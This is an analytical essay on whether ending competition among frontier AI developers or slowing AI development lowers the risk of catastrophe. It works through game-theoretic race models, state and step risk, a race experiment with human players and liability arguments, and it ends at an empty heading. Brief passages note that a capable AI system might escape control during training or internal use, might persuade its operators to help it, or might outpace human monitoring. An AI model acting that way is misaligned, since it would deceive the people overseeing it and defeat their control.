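# Ending the AI race or slowing AI development: which lowers catastrophic risk, and what changes when decision-makers see the need to slow

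## Competition, pace and awareness of danger are three different things

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and these companies compete for customers, investors, staff and computing chips. Governments also compete, mainly those of the United States and China. Many of the people who build these systems think future ones could escape human control or do comparable damage in some other way. One explanation is that competition makes companies hurry, so ending the race would remove most of the danger. Another is that the speed itself is dangerous, so even a developer with no rivals would cause a disaster if it built stronger systems faster than anyone learned to control them.

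The choice between ending the race and slowing development became practical in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but the delay did not bind any other company.

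### Racing, slowing, pausing

Racing dynamics are the pressure on a developer to go faster, or to take less care, because a rival might get ahead. "Race" can also refer more narrowly to a policy that an actor adopts. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an actor as racing when its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to get it to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A developer can face the pressure without adopting the policy. For example, a company whose managers dislike racing may still drop a month of testing because a competitor is about to release something.

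A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately making frontier capabilities advance later than they otherwise would. A chip shortage that sets everyone back a year does not count, since nobody chose it. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capability work stops for a time, though safety research and sales of existing models can continue. Anthropic's November delay falls a little short of a full pause because smaller research runs inside the company would continue, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged. Some proposals make the slowdown conditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Incentives would move computing power and talent out of that work and into applications or safety only if developers crossed a threshold.

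A common rule is a limit on pace or research that binds every developer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers one such rule, under which every lab devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research. An agreement among all the main rivals is not a common rule unless it limits pace or research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not address how fast they develop AI. The milestones that followed in December concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

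Companies can keep competing even when AI development slows. Suppose a law lets each of three companies use at most a tenth of its computing power for capability research. Stronger systems would arrive later, but the companies would still compete for customers and try to get more progress out of every permitted chip, and one of them might still cut a safety test short to ship first.

The reverse case is a fast pace without competition. Gan's model starts with a single frontier that has no rivals in it yet. At full speed, the developer puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. The takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly every field, lasts 18 months. These figures are scenario inputs, not measurements, and several come from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. A developer without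 rivals might still hurry because it wants revenue or expected medical advances sooner, or because it sees no danger. It is unclear whether such motives would be strong enough to produce that speed.

Belief in the danger does not guarantee a slowdown either. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July statement while their companies went on building. The reason, according to the statement, is that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A government could also slow AI development without anyone in it having thought about loss of control, for example by rationing electricity for data centres because of household bills.

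Throughout, "catastrophe" means loss of human control over AI or a failure of comparable scale. Gan uses nearly the same definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead define it by harm, as at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, so their definition also covers a war that nations start to stop each other from getting AGI. Risk figures based on different definitions are not directly comparable.

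### Staying inside the range that is safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes safe development as keeping a developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely.

Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether this works. Safety progress extends the range, for instance through better ways to shape an AI system's motivations or to limit what it could do if it went wrong. Risk evaluation means finding out where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next training run will put them. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and structured arguments that a system is safe. Capability restraint means holding development back when the next step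 would leave the range. He compares this to an expedition into a dark cave with toxic slime on the walls. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for spotting it, and they need the discipline to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

Nobody knows where the edge of the range is. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default would draw no edge at all, as Carlsmith grants, and his picture reduces many kinds of capability to one dimension. It still helps separate competition from pace, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the frontier is at 60 on some scale of capability and rises by 3 points a month, while the edge of the range is at 70 and rises by 1. The frontier crosses the edge after five months, at 75. If the frontier rises by only 1.5 points a month, it crosses after twenty months, at 90, and if it rises by 1 point a month, it never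 crosses. Removing every rival without changing either speed still leaves the crossing at five months. Ending the race therefore helps in this example only if the developer, once free of rivals, slows down or puts more into safety. It might well do both, but we would need evidence about how developers behave to know.

The example assumes that the speed of safety research doesn't depend on the speed of the frontier. Advocates of fast development dispute this. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the advocates' argument, safety researchers need more capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing the frontier also slows safety research. If halving the speed of the frontier also halves the growth of the safe range, the crossing comes after ten months instead of five, but still at capability level 75, so the world gains time but no extra capability that it could use safely.

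Each developer has its own frontier and range, and one careful company does not make the others careful. In a later essay, written in a personal capacity after he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith therefore separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. An actor alone can burn a lead, which means using the time by which it is ahead to work on safety. A company three months ahead can spend up to three months this way before anyone overtakes it. An actor can also drop out, which means slowing down even though it will fall behind, but whoever stays in the race continues to create the risk. Joint restraint, such as a common rule, requires an agreement or an outside authority.

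### Danger per month and danger per step

Going slower is not always safer, because some of the danger comes from standing still. State risk builds up with time spent in some condition, while step risk, also called transition risk, comes from moving to a new one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. The post gives asteroids as the standard example of a state risk, since a strike by 2030 is more probable than a strike by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) draws a comparison with a patient who has severe heart disease and faces a small risk of death every day, which accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the risk afterwards is much lower.

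Applied to AI, state risk is the danger of having systems of a given capability in use, and step risk is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. The usual measure for danger that accumulates is the hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over the months to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

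P = 1 − e^(−H).

If the state risk is 1 percent a month, H over a year is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is a little under 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so December's risk applies only if none has happened by the end of November. At the same monthly risk, P reaches 21 percent after two years and 45 percent after five.

Suppose, as an example of a step risk, that training the next generation of systems carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking two years over the step instead of three months does not change that chance unless someone uses the time to learn how to make the system safer. Two such steps carry a combined 19 percent chance, however far apart they are.

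Gan puts both kinds into one expression for the hazard at any moment:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. In a pause the speed is zero, so the step term vanishes. The state term remains, at whatever capability level the developer stopped at, and it shrinks as safety research adds to S. In Gan's illustrative numbers a year of safety research at the ordinary rate multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Delay is worth having when this gain in knowledge outweighs the extra months of exposure, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that it will.

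Suppose a year of research would cut the risk of the step from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the state risk during that year is 0.2 percent a month, waiting brings the total risk to about 7 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent from going ahead at once. If the state risk is 1 percent a month, waiting raises the total to about 16 percent. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the state risk. In this example, the chance of surviving the step rises from 90 to 95 percent over the year, or about 0.45 percent a month, so waiting lowers the total risk as long as the state risk stays below that rate.

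The state risk in such calculations can come from sources other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* counts nuclear war and asteroid strikes, which remain threats while people wait for an AI system that might help prevent them. Gan's state hazard is the danger from AI systems already running. A pause at a low capability level leaves little of Gan's hazard but all of the non-AI risk, so anyone who argues that delay is dangerous should specify which risk they mean.

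### Believing that AI is powerful, and believing that it is dangerous

A government can "wake up" to AI in at least two ways, which people sometimes conflate. Recognition of power is the belief that advanced AI would give a great advantage to whoever has it. Recognition of danger is the belief that development at the present pace carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

The case for racing depends only on the belief about power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace it to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A president could accept all four without knowing that an AI system might escape control. Many advocates of racing do know this and agree that the risk is substantial, but they expect to solve the control problem along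 the way or fear a rival's victory more.

The word "unacceptable" also matters, because two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and disagree about whether to accept the risk. Bostrom argues that people now alive could have good reason to accept even a high probability, because without superintelligence they will die of disease and old age anyway. Someone who shares his view does not recognise danger in the sense used here, however high their estimate. So a company leader's estimate of the chance of disaster does not by itself show what pace the leader wants.

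### Four cases

Competition and awareness of danger can each be present or absent. The table does not list pace as a separate factor because pace is the outcome to be explained.

| | Decision-makers do not recognise the danger | Decision-makers recognise the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals** | Developers go fast and cut corners; how much of the risk comes from the rivalry, and how much from the speed? | Each would like to go slower and fears being overtaken; does the shared belief produce a common rule, or does everyone wait for someone else? |
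| **No rivals** | One developer goes as fast as money and curiosity take it; does the lack of pressure make it careful enough? | One developer can stop without losing anything to a competitor; does it stop for long enough, and does it use the time well? |

Those who want to end the race want to move the world from the top row to the bottom, while those relying on persuasion or a frightening accident want to move it from left to right. A coordinated slowdown differs from both because it is meant to change the pace while the rivals remain. It presumably needs some recognition of danger to get started, though the electricity bills example suggests that other motives might sometimes be enough.

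Real cases will be messier than the table. One company may recognise the danger while its nearest rival dismisses it, and Carlsmith warns that a dismissive actor may rush ahead whatever the others do and refuse even an agreement that would slow everyone equally. The table also omits recognition of AI's power, which could pull a government towards a race in either column.

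## How competition makes developers less careful

A company can know exactly how dangerous its work is and still neglect safety because a rival is close behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, and researchers still compare later models of AI races with it.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever the losers chose, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

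The larger µ is, the less a team improves its chance of winning by skimping on safety. If µ is 10, capabilities can differ by up to 10 points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point. If µ is 0.1, capabilities differ by at most 0.1 points, so the most careless team wins almost regardless of skill.

In the model, how badly each team wants to win depends on a parameter called enmity. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. At zero enmity, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a competitor succeeded first has high enmity, even if it feels no hatred toward that competitor.

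### Two teams

Suppose two teams have µ and enmity both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A developer can be unsure of its own capability because, even if it knows its budget and staff very well, it may not know how hard AI is to build.

If both teams start at the maximum safety level of 1, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and succeeds in 90 percent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and once it does, the first has a reason to cut again.

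The teams stop at 0.5. A team that cut further to 0.4 would again raise its chance of winning to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff would be 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, compared with 0.25 if it stayed at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it was at the start, even though neither team misjudged the risk at any point.

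With any number of teams that don't know their capabilities, the equilibrium is

safety = µ / (enmity × number of teams),

or total safety if the right-hand side exceeds 1. The formula balances two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the team would have won some of the time anyway (once in n races, if there are n teams), and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous.

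Halving the enmity in the example removes the danger. Each team now gets a payoff of 0.5 when the other succeeds, so both expect 0.75 at total safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would expect only 0.74.

### More rivals, and knowing more about them

The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas with µ at 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
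|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. A team that expects to win only one race in five has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only teams that know they are weak take chances in this version, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

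Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the follower 0.7, and enmity is 1, so a rival's victory is worth nothing to the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by going just below 0.4, and the follower prefers a nearly 40 percent chance of success to losing. The leader is secure only once it cuts its safety level to 0.1, because the follower would then have to abandon all precautions to win. The chance of disaster is then 90 percent. If the capability gap were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance would be 50 percent.

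The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, so the result is weak grounds for concluding that AI companies should keep secrets from each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust. In that model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

The effect of extra rivals isn't settled either. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Every player brings a product to market, and the least restrained product determines the risk for everyone. With more players, one player slightly loosening its restrictions is less likely to change who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Two rivals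 are therefore the worst case, as long as players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. Merging five companies into two would help in the 2013 model but could hurt in Polborn's, while going from two to one helps in both.

### What happens at zero enmity

In the 2013 model, the closest case to an ended race is zero enmity, where several teams are still developing AI but none of them cares who finishes first. If the teams know every team's capability, or know none, not even their own, they all choose total safety and the risk is zero.

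When teams know only their own capability, each team's safety level approaches that capability (up to the maximum of 1) as enmity shrinks towards zero. With two teams and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is still about one in three. Each team wants to win mainly because it expects that any weaker team that won would have been even less careful. At exactly zero enmity there is also an equilibrium in which every team chooses total safety and none could do better. But a little enmity tempts the weakest teams to take risks, which gives the others a reason to follow. Goodwill between developers might therefore not be enough to ensure safety if they don't trust each other's competence.

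The zero risks elsewhere result largely from how the model defines safety. Any team can have total safety if it accepts a lower score, and a developer without rivals wins whatever its score, so it has no reason to choose less than total safety. In Carlsmith's terms, the model assumes that every system anyone could build is already within a patient developer's safety range. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, a developer can't choose total safety even without competition.

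The model also leaves out time. The scores determine which team builds the AI but not when, so a law that made every team take twice as long would not change the scores, the chosen safety levels or the risk. A rule requiring care would change the outcome. If inspectors held both teams in the example to total safety, the more capable team would still win and each team's expected payoff would return to 0.5. But a slowdown is supposed to work by giving people time to learn how to make AI safer, and the model doesn't include that learning. It gives a reason why competition is dangerous, but we can't use it to judge whether ending the race would do more good than slowing everyone down.

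### Speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the choice more closely to how a company faces it. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

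The result on fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Holding the pool fixed isolates the effect of market structure, but in practice a merger might attract new investors, and a new entrant usually brings its own money.

A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, it expects AGI to leave it worse off even if it wins, but it races anyway. Dziuda's explanation, published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, is that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

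A firm can have reason to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 300 if there is one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, which is −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −90. Every firm would prefer the zero it would get if nobody built AGI, but a firm that can't stop its rival is better off winning than staying out. Staying out would be better only if it brought the chance of catastrophe below about 7 percent.

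*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment that each firm can choose when to make. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to deploy as early as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it, as the Harris School's account suggests. It doesn't prove that they reason this way, because a leader who thinks the danger is moderate, or that their own company is more careful than the rest, would do the same. In the model, firms also have a selfish motive to want regulation, because a limit on everyone lets a firm spend more on safety without falling behind. A firm can also gain by committing to caution if rivals believe the commitment, because they then have less reason to hurry.

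In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the market has fewer competitors than the critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. In larger markets they make AGI more dangerous. This is probably because a firm with few competitors has a prize worth protecting, while a firm with many is mostly trying to keep someone else from getting it.

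So a government that rations computing power would delay AGI in either case, but in a market with few firms it might also make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three researchers also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could make private firms more careful too.

This model improves on the 2013 one by making arrival times matter, but Fudenberg and Koh class both as static games, in which firms make their decisions only once. Speed and safety also compete for the same budget, so a firm with given resources can become more careful only by slowing down. The model therefore has no case in which the rivals disappear and the pace stays the same. Gan separates competition from pace by setting research shares over a takeoff period of definite length, which also allows the effect of competition to be quantified.

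### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave instead of assuming, as in models, that players maximise their payoffs. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

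At the end of the game, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but about 7 if it is 90 percent.

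The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 percent. Players' appetite for gambling, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One figure caption reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regression estimates and the discussion indicate less.

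In unplanned analyses, the state of the race predicted Unsafe choices. In one regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

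The tendency in the paper's title, for players who are behind to take more risks, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who are ahead are hard to compare with those who are behind because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead.

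The experiment mostly supports the modest point that people can respond more to a rival's conduct than to the stated size of a risk. A chief executive deciding whether to cut a month of testing might well do the same. But the players were individuals in a short online game, with no colleagues to object or regulators to fine them. They also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the rival and everyone else too. Most importantly for the question of ending the race, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people become without competition.

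### The objection that AI is not a race

The argument so far assumes that being first matters a great deal. Arbel and Tokson (2026), both law professors, reject that assumption in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies as well. They argue that AI development, unlike the space race, has no finish line, because whoever is ahead must keep competing. The only lasting victory in a military AI contest would be to disable the rival permanently, which would mean a war of domination.

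They add that knowledge spreads between companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers that involved more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its competitors too.

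Arbel and Tokson think customers switch between AI models too readily for an early leader to keep the market. They concede that a few producers have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper, but they think AI knowledge spreads more easily.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar argument from history. Nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that still matters. Some inventors got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology.

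If the objection is right, it weakens the reason to race. In the 2013 model, a company that loses little by coming second has low enmity and so takes more care. But this depends on how much the company thinks it would lose, so managers who wrongly believe that second place means ruin will cut the same tests as managers who are right. Arbel and Tokson accept this, and their greatest worry about talk of a race is that it erodes safety, either by putting real pressure on developers or by giving them an excuse.

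Companies can feel pressure to compete even when there is no prize for finishing first, as airlines and supermarkets do. Fudenberg and Koh's game has no such prize. Each firm earns more when its own AI is better and less when its rival's is better, and for some values of the risk and the profits, both firms still race at full speed. Knowledge leaking between companies doesn't remove this pressure. It makes a lead shorter and so less valuable, but it also gives a careful company less time to work on safety before a rival catches up.

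Both essays recognise one case in which being first could be decisive, where AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. The Astral Codex Ten essay, written before GPT-5, is also sceptical, and points out that such a jump would leave no time to correct the system between one level and the next. Anyone who wants to win for this reason therefore has a very strong reason to worry about controlling the AI.

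The jump could matter even if it took months. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement were worried about automated AI research in particular, and Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months. Over such a period, a lead of a few months could bring large profits or a military advantage without making anyone the permanent winner. A report by the research organisation RAND leaves open how long leads last and offers a framework for working out when economic feedback makes a temporary lead permanent. It warns that governments could overreact to a lead that is about to vanish or overlook conditions that would make one last.

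## What would stay dangerous if competition ended and the pace did not change

Suppose one AI company bought all its rivals and went on building stronger systems as fast as before. It would no longer have to drop a safety test because a competitor was about to release something. But it could still build a system that nobody knew how to control. The argument that ending competition leaves some of the danger in place has four premises:

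1. Developers skip some precautions because a rival might get ahead, and this adds to the risk of catastrophe.
2. Capabilities can improve faster than anyone learns to control them, which adds to the risk even when a developer has no rivals.
3. Learning to control stronger systems takes time, and extra money and staff can only partly replace it.
4. Ending competition removes the rival-driven reason for skipping precautions, but it doesn't by itself give safety researchers more time.

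Suppose, for illustration, that one new AI system in five has a dangerous flaw and that today's tests catch three quarters of these flaws. A company that skips the tests because it is in a hurry releases a flawed system 20 percent of the time. A company that runs every test and fixes the flaws it finds does so 5 percent of the time. If all its rivals left the race, the hurried company could cut its rate from 20 percent to 5, but getting below 5 percent would require better tests.

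The premises don't show which source is larger, and Gan's model is an attempt to estimate that. The premises also need testing, because each is weaker than it first appears.

### Precautions that a monopolist would skip

The race models support the first premise, and the experiment with human players supports it more weakly. But rivals are only one reason to skip precautions. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributes the industry's underinvestment in safety to three problems: racing, regulation that lags behind the technology, and AI companies being "judgment proof", meaning they couldn't pay for all the damage they might be liable for. As Lawfare explains, a company's liability effectively stops at what it can pay, so beyond that point it has no financial reason to take more care as the possible damage grows.

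Suppose a company worth $500 billion has AI that could cause $10 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the world but only $0.5 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. The company is therefore better off skipping the precaution, even if it has no rivals.

A merger would help here even if the companies weren't racing. If five such companies merged, the new one would have $2.5 trillion to lose, so the precaution would be worth $2.5 billion to it and it would pay the $1 billion. The Oxford article proposes getting a similar effect without a merger by making all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. But liability gives a developer no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no courts, so its only stake there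 is what it would lose along with everyone else.

Competition can also make companies more careful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives three examples: rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A monopolist has less reason to do any of this. Forethought doesn't know whether this "race to the top" outweighs the pressure to cut corners, but the effect makes competition less harmful than the 2013 model suggests, so ending it would help less.

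### Whether money can replace time

The second premise depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, which nobody knows. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If control is very easy, a careful developer can go as fast as it likes and the premise is false. If control is impossible, going slower only postpones the catastrophe, and the developer would have to stop. Pace matters most in between, where researchers can solve the problem but need more time than the developer would otherwise give them.

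Trial and error may not work in that middle range. New abilities can surprise even the people who trained a model, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and a sufficiently capable system could escape before release, during training or internal use by its developer. People who lost control of an AI more powerful than themselves probably wouldn't get a second attempt.

Still, a developer with no rivals could do a lot for safety without slowing down. It could start by moving staff and computing power into safety research. In the earlier example, the frontier (at 60, rising by 3 points a month) crossed the edge of the safety range (at 70, rising by 1) after five months. If the extra resources make the edge rise by 2 points a month, the frontier crosses it after ten months, at 90. If they make it rise by 3, the frontier stays within the safety range even at full speed.

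Tripling the speed of safety research would probably take more than three times as many researchers, though, because they duplicate work and wait for each other's results. If progress grows with the square root of effort, tripling progress takes nine times the effort. A developer that uses half its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety, as in Gan's scenario, would have to raise the safety share to 45 percent, leaving 5 percent for customers. If progress were proportional to effort, 15 percent for safety would be enough, which looks feasible, especially for a monopolist whose customers have nowhere else to go. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

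Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. To find out how a system behaves over six months of use in a hospital, researchers have to wait six months. If each generation of systems fails in a new way, researchers can't study the new failures until that generation exists. At an unchanged pace, a larger budget wouldn't give them more months to do so before the next generation arrives.

AI research assistants might shorten many of these steps. But people would have to check their safety results, because the assistants are the same kind of system whose reliability is in doubt. That checking also takes time. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI could speed up AI research so much that humans can no longer reliably monitor it.

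A developer without rivals could also share findings more freely. Companies now have a commercial reason to withhold safety results that would reveal how their models work. After a merger, all the researchers could see everything. The gain would be real but mostly one-time. If pooling knowledge moved the edge of the safety range from 70 to 76 but left its growth at 1 point a month, the crossing would come after eight months instead of five.

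Better security would make it harder for outsiders to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works. Some security measures, such as limits on what data can leave the company's computers, might also help contain a misbehaving system. They would do less against a system that persuades its operators to help it.

Having fewer projects lowers the risk from mistakes that are particular to one company, such as a badly configured test. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer. But having fewer projects doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved, because five companies using similar methods would probably all fail in the same way, and so would one.

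So the fourth premise needs the qualification "by itself". Ending competition frees resources that a developer could spend on safety, and it lets the developer slow down without losing customers to a rival. But whether the developer does either depends on why it was hurrying.

### Reasons to hurry that need no rival

The essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), published on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four forces behind the rush to build AGI: competition, money, military supremacy, and the inertia of a culture in which people see technological progress as good and inevitable. Competition and the military motive depend on rivals, but money and inertia would remain without them.

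Revenue would still give a monopolist a reason to keep going, though probably a weaker one than the fear of losing the whole market. The company earns more if it has a better product a year sooner, its investors want their money back on schedule, and its chips lose value as they age. If a data centre cost $100 billion and loses a fifth of its value each year, leaving it idle for a year costs $20 billion plus lost sales. But a pause in frontier training doesn't have to leave chips idle, because the company can use them to run existing models for customers. A monopolist also gains less from a new model than a challenger would, since the new model partly replaces one it already sells at a profit.

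Impatience for the benefits could be a stronger motive. About 60 million people die each year. A chief executive who believes that AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths would expect a year's delay to lose six million lives, whether or not anyone else is building AGI. Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk uses similar reasoning and doesn't involve a race. The executive should also count the people who would die in a catastrophe, so this motive justifies haste only if a delay would lose more lives than it would be expected to save by reducing the risk.

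Some developers also think the risk is low. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that too many players in AI don't want to slow down and don't believe in the risks. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects they would welcome a better chance of winning and easier recruiting. Such companies would presumably not slow down if their rivals dropped out.

If competition ends because one company takes over the others, the pace afterward depends on which company it is. Suppose the leaders of three companies put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 5 and 20 percent. While they compete, the least worried leader tends to set the pace. A takeover by the most worried leader might bring a long delay. But the least worried leader has probably invested most aggressively and may be in the best position to buy the other companies. If that happened, the takeover would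 remove the only people who wanted to slow down.

When AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, each improvement can speed up the next, so development can accelerate without anyone deciding to go faster. If the frontier rises by 3 points a month and that rate grows by 10 percent every month, the frontier will be rising by more than 9 points a month after a year. Managers would have to intervene just to keep the pace constant. Competition can also occur inside a single organisation, as Forethought notes, because teams may race each other for computing power or credit.

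### Do AI companies want to be held back?

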